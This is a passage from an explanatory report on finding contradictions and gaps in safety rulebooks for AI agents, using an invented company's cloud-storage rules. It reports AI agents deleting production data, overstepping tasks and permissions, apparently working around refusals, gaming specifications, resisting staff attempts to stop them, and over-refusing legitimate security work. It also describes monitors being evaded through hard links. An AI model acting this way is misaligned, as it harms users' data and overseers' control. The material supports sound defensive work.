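VEPA also checks for regressions, which are events that the old rules decided correctly and the new ones get wrong. A language model proposes several updates. Software discards any that are badly formed or contain a conflict, then chooses one that fixes recent errors without causing many regressions. A rule takes effect only after enough feedback supports it. That is sensible for a rule that a model has guessed from a few examples, but a company shouldn't wait for feedback before it enforces a ban on deleting customer data.

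In a test that mixed events from three safety benchmarks, VEPA reached an F1 score of about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and needless blocks. Removing the checking software lowered the score by 0.13, but that version also accepted badly formed rules, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the overlap check alone.

The overlap check is exact, but only for events in VEPA's own format. A language model first converts each action into that format by filling in fields such as the tool, the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. If the model labels a production volume as staging, the rules will still give a consistent result, but they will treat the volume as staging.

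### Cedar: proofs about every possible request

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules, developed at AWS. Its rules either permit or forbid, and a request succeeds only if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. The language is simple enough for software to translate a whole policy into conditions for a solver. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced a free toolkit for checking policies. Rust Digger's *cedar policy symcc*, a page about Cedar's translation software, lists six properties the software can prove. When a property doesn't hold, the software can produce a request that shows why.

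| Property | How the invented company could use it |
|---|---|
| The policy never causes an error | Find a rule that fails when a volume has no "last used" date |
| The policies always deny | Find a permission that a prohibition cancels completely |
| The policies always allow | Find a kind of action that nothing restricts |
| One set permits everything that another permits | Confirm that an edit hasn't given the agent new access |
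| Two sets are equivalent | Confirm that a tidied rulebook makes the same decisions |
| Two sets never permit the same request | Confirm that two agents can't change the same volumes |

The second check would expose the useless rule that allowed snapshots above 90%. These proofs are stronger than ordinary tests because, as Vatsa and colleagues explain, the solver checks every request the policy's vocabulary can describe, while a test suite compares policies on a limited number of requests.

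A Cedar policy permits or forbids a request, so it can't express a duty such as R2. It also doesn't store earlier requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) points out that this makes rules about the order of actions hard to write. For R3, another program would have to check whether a snapshot exists and pass the result to Cedar.

### FORGE: rules that depend on earlier actions

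A system called FORGE can handle R3 more directly, because it records the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write its rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. R3 might look like this:

`Deny(a) :- DeletesVolume(a, v), not HasSnapshot(v).`

The line means "deny action a if it deletes volume v and v has no snapshot". Other rules can derive from the record whether a snapshot exists. If the rules both allow and deny an action, the denial takes precedence, and if they do neither, a default applies.

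Before the rules go live, developers can search them for contradictions between allow and deny rules, and for rules made redundant by broader ones. They can also check under what conditions FORGE would block an action. It would always block `page_engineer`, for example. However, Palumbo and colleagues warn that these analyses aren't always complete for recursive policies, in which a rule refers back to itself, so finding no contradiction in them may not prove that none exists.

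Their experiments measured how well FORGE enforces rules, not how many faults the analyses find. In one experiment, a group of agents had to get a supervisor's approval before searching a database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents searched without approval 40 times in 15 runs. With FORGE, 40 attempts were blocked, the agents then used a tool to request approval, and all 15 runs ended with the right answer. The agents could recover because the policy let them use the approval tool, whereas R6 does not let agents use `page_engineer`.

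### CLASH: finding contradictions in prose

Large organisations often spread their rules across many documents. A backup policy, a change policy and an on-call handbook may all apply to the same agent, even though different people wrote them in different years. *CLASH*, by As Sami, Tang and colleagues at the University of South Florida (2026), presents a way to search such collections without first translating the documents into formal rules.

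They say two clauses contradict each other if both apply in some situation where no single course of action can satisfy both. This definition covers duties. It also avoids false alarms about rules for different groups, since a rule for permanent staff can't contradict one for temporary staff if nobody belongs to both groups.

The difficulty is the number of comparisons. A collection of n clauses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 1,755 clauses in one local government's personnel policies make about 1.54 million. CLASH reduces the work in two stages:

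1. A language model adds a sentence of context to each clause and writes an imaginary clause that would contradict it. A search program uses both to find the 25 most promising matches for each clause. That left about 31,000 pairs in the local government's policies, and a quick check by a small model reduced them to 490.
2. A stronger model reads each remaining pair together with the five clauses before and after each one, and decides whether the contradiction is real.

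The surrounding text helps a model avoid false alarms because an exception often appears in the next sentence. When GPT-5.1 read only the two clauses, it found 81 of the 100 contradictions that the researchers had planted in the local government's policies and raised 29 false alarms. With the surrounding text, it found 76 and raised 5 false alarms. Across three collections, the best F1 scores ranged from 0.840 to 0.921. Asking a model to list the contradictions in a whole document worked much worse, with fewer than 14% of its reports correct.

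Contradictions between documents were harder to find. In the local government's policies, the models found 82–94% of contradictions within a single document but only 55–59% of those between two documents. The researchers wrote the test contradictions for both personnel collections, and real ones may be less obvious. CLASH also found five real contradictions in the original texts of a university and a US federal agency. One university regulation let the university dismiss employees without permanent status and gave them no right to file a grievance, while another gave them a right to complain if the university applied a regulation wrongly.

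CLASH compares clauses only in pairs, so it would probably miss the conflict between R3, R4 and R5. Extending it to groups of three would take a lot of computation, because 1,755 clauses form about 900 million such groups.

### What depends on the translation

No single product described here would find every fault in the example rulebook.

| Method | What it can prove | What it would find in R1 to R6 |
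|---|---|---|
| A solver, with duties included | Whether any action satisfies all the rules in a given state | All the faults, if the company also describes how the agent obtains approval |
| NOMOS | That no single rule has any of the listed structural faults | None of them, because it has no duties and checks for deadlocks one rule at a time |
| VEPA | That no allow rule overlaps a refuse rule | None of them, because it has no duties and R1 and R6 both refuse |
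| Cedar's analysis | Whether a property holds for every possible request | That the policy always refuses `page_engineer`, but not that R1 depends on it |
| FORGE's analyses | When the rules block an action, though not always completely | The same as Cedar's |
| CLASH | Nothing, because a language model makes the judgement | Probably the clash between R1 and R2 |

All of these methods except CLASH work on formal rules, so their results apply to the original policy only if it was translated accurately. The contradiction in the solver example depends on counting a snapshot as "something new" under R4. If the company meant only new volumes, the contradiction disappears.

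A bad translation can look reasonable. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician lets band members download an album from an app. One translation checks whether the user has the role "band member", which would also let in members of other bands on the app. Every later check would use the same definition, so none could detect the mistake. Their system therefore shows a reviewer, either a person or a language model, each small piece of the translation beside its source sentence. In 200 test cases with a known correct policy, the system produced an equivalent policy 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

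People also make mistakes when translating policies into rules. NOMOS turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which another clause allowed. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to measure violations contained the same error, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it. The researchers found the resulting false refusals only by examining individual conversations.

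Other projects ask a language model to judge the translation. Mondl and colleagues use software to find contradictions and rules that never apply, and a second model to judge whether the rules match the prose. They tested the rules on recorded sessions of an agent working with medical records. In one group of ordinary sessions, the rules blocked 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record. Some of those blocks may have been needless, because the researchers measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not how much useful work the rules stopped. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it.

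The invented company has only six rules, so its engineers could do this by hand. They would need to decide, for example, whether a restart counts as a "change" under R1 and whether an old snapshot satisfies R3. They should record those decisions next to the rules so that later editors don't have to guess.

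## How are gaps in a rulebook found?

A rulebook with no contradictions can still let an agent lose customers' data. To look for such gaps, the company has to ask a solver a different question from the one it asked about contradictions:

∃ state ∃ action: (R1 ∧ … ∧ R6) ∧ ¬(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3)

Can the agent ever follow all six rules and still defeat one of the three purposes? Doing nothing counts as an action.

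A rulebook still needs to be searched for gaps when it uses default deny. Default deny blocks any call that no rule permits, but the rules may permit calls they shouldn't. If a rule permits the deletion of any staging volume that has a snapshot, the gate will allow every such deletion, including a disastrous one. Default deny also can't make the agent do something useful that no rule requires.

### Effects, states and duties

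Some gaps come from an effect that the rules don't describe. For example, deleting a volume also erases any snapshots stored on it, so an agent can obey R3 and still defeat P1.

Other gaps come from states that the rules don't distinguish. R1 to R6 divide the company's systems into staging and production. Suppose the volume `staging-09` is labeled staging, but the production billing service reads a tax table from it at the end of each quarter. An engineer asks the agent to clear out old staging volumes, and the agent snapshots `staging-09` and deletes it. The gate doesn't apply R1, because it checks only the label. When billing fails weeks later, someone has to work out what is missing and restore it, which could easily take longer than the 15 minutes in P2.

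A gap can also be a duty that nobody wrote down. R3 requires a snapshot, but no rule requires anyone to check that the snapshot can be restored. If it is damaged, the log will still show a snapshot followed by a deletion, as R3 requires, and the company will find out only when it needs the data.

A solver can find these gaps only if its model includes the relevant facts. If the company's model treats "a snapshot exists" as meaning "the data is safe", the solver will report that R3 protects P1.

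### Proving that a sequence of actions can't do harm

Some gaps appear only after several actions, each of which looks harmless. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a way to search for them. The people who write the policy state a condition that must never arise. The aim is then to prove that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can bring it about:

∀ sequence: ¬bad(state after the sequence)

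The proof has two parts. One shows that the system doesn't start in a bad state, and the other shows that no single permitted action can move it from a good state to a bad one. If both hold, no sequence of permitted actions can reach a bad state. If the proof fails, the search looks for a sequence that does. A language model writes the proof or suggests the sequence, and a program called Lean checks it. The search has a limited budget, so it may end without finding a proof or a sequence.

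Tether tracks files, not cloud volumes, but the same method would work for the invented company. Its bad condition could be "some data no longer exists anywhere". If the model records that the provider stores snapshots on the original volume, the search will quickly find the two-step sequence that defeats R3. The company might then change R3 to "delete a volume only if a snapshot of it exists somewhere else". A longer sequence defeats that rule too:

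1. The agent snapshots `staging-03`, and the provider stores the snapshot on `staging-14`.
2. The agent deletes `staging-03`, which has a snapshot elsewhere.
3. The agent snapshots `staging-14` to a separate backup service. This copies the volume's own data but not the snapshots stored on it.
4. The agent deletes `staging-14`, which also has a snapshot elsewhere. The last copy of `staging-03` disappears with it.

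A rule against deleting the last copy of any data would prevent this. To prove that the new rule is enough, the company would have to check all six tools. The proof might fail at `change_config`, for example, if one setting controls how long the provider keeps snapshots.

### What Tether proved and what it left out

Sistla and colleagues built Tether for agents that run commands on a computer. It runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does, and holds outgoing network requests until it has checked them. It also gives files labels, such as "public" or "sensitive", which follow the data when the agent copies it. In one example, Tether lets an agent upload a harmless report but blocks the identical command after the agent copies a confidential list of servers into the report.

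The researchers' test policy has 24 rules. Ten cover network traffic, seven cover handling secret or untrusted data, six cover protected system files, and one covers gaining administrator rights. The researchers proved seven guarantees about the policy for sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local network.

They then replayed recorded runs from two sets of programming and system-administration tasks. Claude Code's auto mode judged the same runs, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

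| Monitor | Attacks stopped, out of 344 | Harmless runs stopped, out of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Tether stopped 74 harmless runs. In 57 of them, the agent had edited a protected file or contacted an outside address when the task didn't require it, so Tether was arguably right to stop them. In the other 17, the agent had run a command, such as a search through every file, that opened secret files.

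The perfect score covers only attacks that Tether can represent. The researchers left out runs that used databases or programs in the background, because Tether doesn't model what happens inside them. It can refuse such operations, but it can't yet distinguish a harmless database query from one that erases a table. Some of the other runs depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote, such as malicious code in a file it was allowed to edit, which no rule about files and network traffic can catch. The researchers also refined their rules by running them on recordings from these benchmarks, so the rules might do less well against new attacks.

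One gap in Tether's policy is that it doesn't protect ordinary data from deletion. The policy allows whatever no rule forbids, and its rule on deletions covers only a list of system files. An agent could therefore erase a user's whole project without breaking any of the seven guarantees. A request to delete a cloud volume would appear to Tether only as network traffic. Like other gates, Tether also can't enforce a rule that requires an agent to do something.

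The model of effects can be incomplete too. The researchers tested Tether with randomly generated commands and with an agent instructed to get around it. The tests revealed effects that Tether had missed, such as those of hard links, which give a file a second name. Fixing the faults over three versions reduced the attacking agent's success rate from 40% to 0%.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

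A proof like Tether's starts with a bad condition that somebody has already thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use in fields such as aviation, helps people list such conditions. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which need not involve a broken part. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI system can work exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to a loss. The deletion of `staging-09` is an accident of this kind, because the agent, the gate and the provider all work as designed.

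Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide the analysis into four steps. The invented company could carry them out as follows.

1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. The company's three purposes give it three losses: customer data lost for good, a long outage, and storage over budget. The engineers who use staging would add a fourth, the loss of their own test work, which none of the purposes covers. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst case.
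2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The engineer instructs the agent, and the agent sends calls through the gate to the provider. If `list_volumes` doesn't show which servers read a volume, the drawing reveals that the agent has no way to learn that billing needs `staging-09`.
3. Take each command and ask how it could cause a hazard.
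4. Ask why that might happen. The label on a volume may be out of date, for example, or the provider may report that a snapshot is finished before it is.

The company could list three hazards:

- H1: Data that someone needs has no copy that can be restored.
- H2: A production service lacks something it needs to run.
- H3: Unused data keeps filling the storage.

The third step looks for four ways a command can be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or applies it too long. The *Handbook* uses a table with a column for each way and a row for each command. The row for `delete_volume` is shown below as a column.

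| Type | Unsafe situation | Hazard | Does a rule prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Old staging volumes fill the storage and the agent deletes none | H3 | R5 does above 90%, unless R3 and R4 get in the way |
| Given wrongly | The agent deletes `staging-09`, which billing needs | H2 | No |
| Given wrongly | The agent deletes a volume that holds its own snapshots | H1 | No |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes a volume before anyone has tested its snapshot | H1 | R3 requires a snapshot first, but not a test |
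| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because a deletion is a single command | None | Not applicable |

The company can reverse each unsafe situation to get a rule, such as "Do not delete a volume that a production service reads." The last type applies only to commands that continue over time. If the company treated a whole clean-up as one command, it would also notice that no rule requires the agent to stop once it has freed enough space.

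According to the *STPA Handbook*, the four types are provably complete. The table can still be incomplete, because people have to think of the situations. Someone who didn't know that staging and production could share a volume might fill in every cell and never think of `staging-09`.

### Published analyses of AI agents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They listed six losses and eight hazards. They then had a language model draft about 250 scenarios that could lead to a loss, and reduced these to about 30 general types.

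One finding was that an order to shut down the agent can come too late, either because a warning is delayed or because the organisation takes too long to decide. Another was that withdrawing a permission may have no effect if the agent still holds an old token. Shutting the agent down halfway through a job can also leave a system in a broken state. Rules R1 to R6 in the example rulebook don't cover any of these problems, nor do they specify who may stop the agent or what should happen to its unfinished work.

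The same analysis shows that a table can miss hazards. The column for wrong timing or order is blank for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Yet running two commands in the wrong order can do harm, for example by deleting a file before copying it. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would probably produce different lists and that theirs isn't exhaustive. They also had no operational data to check whether the hazards occur in practice.

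Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, used STPA to write rules for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to a colleague. The researchers asked what each affected person would value, defined losses as harm to those values, and wrote rules to prevent the losses. They banned the agent from emailing details that should be kept private from the recipient, to protect the user's privacy, and required it to email every attendee after each change, because the other attendees need timely news.

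They then built a formal model of the agent and searched it for violations. The search soon found private data leaking into an email when the model had no rules, but found no violations once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. Unlike Tether's proofs, the search covered sequences only up to a fixed length, and the rules had not yet run on a working agent.

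*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied the method to AI tools that help with safety analysis. It found hazards that can occur without any mistake in the model's output, such as unlogged model calls and reports sent out with unresolved errors.

STPA's main drawback is the work it takes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 20 commands could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. The invented company has only 24 cells to consider for its six tools, and a few engineers could work through them in an afternoon. A company whose agent can run any shell command would first have to decide how to group the commands.

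### Replaying past accidents

A company can also test its rules against past accidents. It writes down what the agent knew, what it did and in what order, then checks which rule would have stopped the accident. The table does this for three of the accidents described earlier. The last column changes a detail of each accident, since rules that stop the original may not stop a close variation.

| Accident | What R1 to R6 would do | What a variation reveals |
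|---|---|---|
| PocketOS: deletion of a production volume and its backups | R1 requires approval, if the gate recognises the volume as production | If an engineer approves and the agent takes a snapshot on the same volume, the data is still lost |
| Replit: deletion of data during a freeze | R6 refuses the database command, because no rule mentions it | No rule lets the company declare a freeze, so the agent could go on making changes to staging |
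| DataTalks.Club: destruction of everything on a list | R6 refuses `terraform destroy` for the same reason | The agent could delete every staging volume one at a time, because no rule limits the number |

Accidents that people caused can also help find gaps. Replaying the loss of *The Challenge*, which TV4 blames partly on a failed backup, would show that the rulebook doesn't require anyone to test snapshots.

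This method uses real events, so the results are hard to dismiss as far-fetched. But public reports often leave out details that decide the answer, such as whether the software could have known that a volume belonged to production. The recordings that Sistla and colleagues replayed were more complete, but they came from test environments with planted attacks. A company may also write its new rules too narrowly. For example, a ban on `terraform destroy` would prevent a repeat of one accident but would not block a different command with the same effect.

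### Giving the same rule to several models

If capable models interpret a rule differently, the rule may be unclear or may not cover the case. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave.

Researchers took pairs of values from a list of 3,307, such as following the user's instructions and giving good business advice. Language models then wrote requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers gave more than 300,000 of these requests to 12 models from four companies. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the spread of the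 models' scores. The models differed sharply on over 70,000 requests.

To test whether disagreement pointed to faults in a specification, the researchers checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published specification. Three models, one of which was also among the five being tested, judged the answers by majority vote. All five models' answers had problems in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. When every answer fails, the specification may be impossible to follow. In some cases, it required models both to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid helping with possible harm.

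Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that a rule is faulty. Even in the group with the most disagreement, at least one model gave an acceptable answer about nine times out of ten. The judges also interpreted the document differently, and any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, about a home-school science course that left out evolution, they disagreed on whether a response with no false statements could still be inaccurate because of what it omitted.

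Agreement among models can be misleading too. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the refusals broke the document's rule about presenting any point of view. People may dispute that reading, but if it is right, comparing the models' answers would not have revealed the problem.

The invented company could try this with little effort by describing a few dozen situations to several models and asking whether each rule allows the action. For example, does R1 cover a staging volume that production reads? Does a snapshot from last month satisfy R3? Does "unused" in R5 mean that nobody has changed the volume, or that nobody has changed or read it? Where the answers differ, the engineers should decide what they meant and rewrite the rule. They should also answer the questions themselves before reading the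 models' answers, because the models may all share an assumption that is wrong for this company.

### Why a search can't show that no gap remains

Whether a rulebook has a gap depends on what actions do in the real world, but these methods work from descriptions, past events or chosen examples. A proof covers only the effects and bad conditions in its model. STPA depends on the situations the analysts imagine, accident replay depends on what has already gone wrong, and comparing models depends on the questions somebody asks. The world also changes, so a proof can stay mathematically valid after it no longer describes the company's system.

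The company can estimate how many gaps it has missed by having two people search separately. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. Suppose one person finds 10 gaps, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second person found 4 of the first person's 10, or 40%. If the second person also found 40% of all the gaps, there are about 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 in total. Together the two have found 14, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both people are likely to notice the obvious gaps and overlook the obscure ones. If their lists matched exactly, the estimate would be zero remaining gaps, but both people could still have missed the same ones.

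Some protections work even against gaps nobody has found. A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final, like the one Railway extended after the PocketOS accident, would give the company time to recover a volume deleted because of a wrong label, a misplaced snapshot or a cause nobody had considered. The delay wouldn't save `staging-09`, though, if the billing service didn't need the tax table until weeks later.

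## What unwanted effects do safety rules have?

People usually respond to a gap in the rules by adding another, but a new rule can also do harm. Rule R4 forbids the agent to create anything new while storage is over 90% full. Its writers were thinking of volumes and snapshots. Suppose they later give the agent a tool for opening incident tickets and add a rule allowing its use. Read literally, R4 still blocks the tool when storage reaches 91%, so the agent can't open a ticket to report that storage is nearly full.

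Researchers have measured some unwanted effects of rules, while others rest on a few reports or on reasoning.

| Effect | How it happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Needless block | A rule's wording covers harmless actions | Measured in tests |
| Substitution | After a refusal, the agent pursues the same goal by other means | Practitioners' reports |
| Distorted goal | The agent meets a target in a way that defeats its purpose | An invented example and one reported case |
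| Harmful inaction | A ban or an approval step delays a repair | Measured on test systems, and one company's account of real outages |
| Overload | The model follows each rule less reliably as the list grows | Measured, mostly in writing tasks |
| Weakened safeguards | People stop reading requests, switch checks off or widen permissions | Survey answers and accident reports |

### Blocks that stop harmless work

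OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can read a user's email, edit files and run commands. *SafeClaw-R* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) added a check before each OpenClaw action that allows the action, blocks it or holds it for review. In a test on about 2,000 requests involving Google's email, calendar and document services, the check decided correctly in 95.2% of cases, compared with 61.6% for simple text patterns. The check wrongly stopped 7 of the 205 harmless requests, or 3.4%.

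These mistakes had a common cause. The rules looked at what an action touched and ignored what the action did to it.

| Harmless request | Why the check stopped it |
|---|---|
| Export contacts to the user's own computer | The rule didn't distinguish a local folder from an outside address |
| Add a tab to a spreadsheet | The rule treated this like overwriting the data |
| Discard draft emails | The rule matched the word "draft", although discarding drafts makes a leak less likely |
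| Log in again | The rule grouped logins with requests for wider access |

Seven errors are too few to give a precise rate, and the requests came from a test set, not from ordinary work. The cause of the errors is more useful to know than the rate, because R4 has the same fault. It covers anything new, from a ticket of a few kilobytes to a one-terabyte snapshot.

Wang and colleagues recommend a second check of the verb and say it can substantially reduce needless blocks, though they give no figures. The invented company could rewrite R4 to restrict actions by their effect: "While storage is over 90% full, do nothing that adds more than one gigabyte." The agent could then open tickets. But the gate would need the size of a snapshot before the agent made it, and a thousand small additions could still fill the disk.

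A numerical limit can also be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. The check's rule about mass email blocked some newsletters to 50 to 80 people even when the user had a good reason. It also sometimes reduced a block to a review when a request to email 500 people came with a plausible excuse. Wang and colleagues suggest setting a firm ceiling and always sending requests in a range below it to a person, which means more approval requests.

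Even a rule about effects can be too broad. In Yan's experiment, the day's tasks required some of the spending, sending and deleting, but not all of it. A rule that banned all spending, all sending or all deleting would have stopped necessary work.

Needless blocks can come from the model as well as from the company's rules, because developers train models to refuse some requests. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from student teams who were defending live systems in a competition. The models refused or gave only vague help on 12.2% of them. The figure was 43.8% for requests about making systems more secure and zero for requests about reading logs. When students said they had authorisation, the models refused 21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% of the rest, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. The models date from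 2024, so these rates are out of date. A company should still test its current model on security work, because an agent that meets a refusal in the middle of a repair may simply stop, whereas a student can reword the request.

### What an agent does after a refusal

After a safety rule blocks an action, the agent still has its task. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited people through professional contacts and social media, and relied on what participants remembered.

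One interviewee, debugging with Codex in a mode that should have asked for permission, refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals, but Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent in this position may have found an acceptable alternative. The interviewee couldn't tell which had happened, and that is a problem even if the agent did nothing wrong.

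"No" is an ambiguous answer. An engineer who refuses to let an agent delete `staging-14` may mean "choose another volume" or "delete nothing tonight", and the agent receives the same answer in both cases. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users refuse either a single action or a whole approach. That would make the answer clearer, but it would add another decision for someone who may already be tired of answering.

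The company could instead use every refusal message to tell the agent to stop and report. This is appropriate when the agent has tried to delete something in production. But the agent would also give up on tasks it could finish safely, for example when it doesn't need the sensitive file it asked to read.

Agents can also go beyond their tasks while staying within their permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the README, the file that introduces a project.

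Two benchmarks have measured this kind of overreach. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and found that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI took actions beyond the task in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before it continues. In *SNARE* (2026), which covers 10,000 runs, about one in five harmless tasks led to unauthorised extra actions. Its scenarios are designed to bring out this behaviour, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower. Neither benchmark compares agents before and after a refusal, so the claim that blocks *cause* agents to overreach is plausible but still rests on reports like the interviewee's.

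Stating the limits of a task can reduce overreach. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code's overreach rate in the first benchmark was 0.0% when the request stated what the agent had authority to do and 17.1% when it didn't. Yang and colleagues' tests of automatic reviewers had similar results. But the survey suggests that the agent was responding to the statement of its authority and not working out the limits from the task itself. If so, an engineer who has only seen the agent behave well with that statement may not expect it to overreach without it.

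### Targets that distort the goal

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent with the task of maximising a system's uptime, the time it is running. The agent might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart, which reduces uptime. This would increase uptime but make the system easier to attack. The agencies call this specification gaming.

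R2 has a milder form of the problem. Its purpose, P2, is to restore service within 15 minutes, but the rule requires a restart. If a faulty update caused the outage, a restart runs the faulty software again, and the agent has obeyed R2 while customers still have no service.

One reported case may be a real example. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), ABC News reported in August that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The directorate treats the case as specification gaming, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes the agent as removing the customer while testing what the booking system would let it do. On that account, the removal was a careless experiment, and a better-worded goal might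 not have prevented it. Either way, the goal came from a user's request, not a safety rule, so the case doesn't show how often rules distort goals.

The agencies recommend pairing each goal with explicit prohibitions and running tests that try to provoke shortcuts. R2 could become "restore the service within 15 minutes, and never turn off a security setting to do it". This version is closer to P2, but it lets the agent choose the repair, and the agent may choose badly. Each added prohibition can also block harmless work.

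### When a ban prolongs an outage

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites. In *Code Orange* (2025), the company says that two outages took too long to fix, partly because its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. On 18 November 2025 the network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. In November some customers also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was down.

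The people locked out were staff, not AI agents, and Cloudflare doesn't say how many minutes the locks added. Easier emergency access would have helped end the outages, but they don't support loosening rules in general. Each began with a configuration change that reached the whole network within seconds, without the gradual rollout that Cloudflare already required for new software. Stricter rules about changes could have prevented the outages.

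At Cloudflare, only a handful of people had emergency access, and they had few tools. The company built backup authorisation for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill in April 2026. The work took months of engineering, and Cloudflare now has to protect each extra access route against attackers.

For agents, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, measured how much caution costs. They caused five kinds of fault in a test version of a social network, 100 times each. A language model proposed repairs from a fixed list, and software tried each one on a simplified copy of the system. A gate then gave the repair a score:

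RC = 1 − (B ÷ B_max) × (1 − r)

B is how much of the system the repair would disrupt, and B_max is the highest B among the repairs proposed for that incident. The value r, from 0 to 1, is how easily someone can undo the repair. The repair runs if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise waits for a person.

A restart has an r of 0.10, so if it would disrupt half as much as the most disruptive option, it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. That is below the default threshold of 0.6, so the restart waits for a person's approval. Undoing a configuration change has an r of 0.90 and always passes at that threshold. Oddly, when a restart is the only repair proposed, B equals B_max and the score is 0.10, so a person has to approve it even if it would disrupt very little.

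Raising the threshold reduced harm, but fewer faults were over within five minutes.

| Threshold | Harm rate | Recovered within five minutes | Repairs sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.55 | Under 4% | 90% | 28% |
| 0.70 | Under 4% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.90 | Under 2% | 65% | 80% |

As the threshold rose from 0.55 to 0.90, recovery fell by 25 percentage points while harm fell by less than four. Some caution still helped, because bad repairs caused new failures. At the default threshold, 87.4% of faults were resolved in time, compared with 78.0% when the model's repairs ran unchecked. The exact values are somewhat doubtful, since Cai and colleagues report 5.2% harm at the default threshold in their main results but under 4% in their test of thresholds.

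A gate can also delay an agent without sending anything to a person. In one run of *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test in which agents keep online services working, Claude Code correctly identified the failing service. It tried two settings changes that didn't help and a patch that the policy gate rejected. By the time it reached the right repair, the fault had only two minutes left to run in the test, which was not long enough for the repair to take effect. The gate caused at most one of the three delays.

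Acting can be worse than waiting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that an Australian telecommunications firm's bot repeatedly sent out technicians by mistake, at substantial cost, even while staff tried to stop it. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, argue that a wrong repair is often worse than no repair. Their software can make a repair, ask a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing.

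It also adjusts how readily it asks people, based on how certain the diagnosis is, how important the service is and how busy the engineers on duty are. In tests on a simulated train-booking service, it sent 36.5% of decisions to people, compared with 43.8% for a version with a fixed threshold. It solved about as many incidents and made slightly fewer wrong repairs (11.2% against 12.4%), so asking more often didn't make the system safer. But it asks fewer questions when engineers are busy, so it gets the least supervision when the most is going wrong.

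### Too many rules for a model to follow

Each rule that exists only as text competes with the others for the model's attention. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as using or avoiding a particular word, and software checked every rule. The table shows how often three of the models obeyed all the rules at once.

| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
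|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
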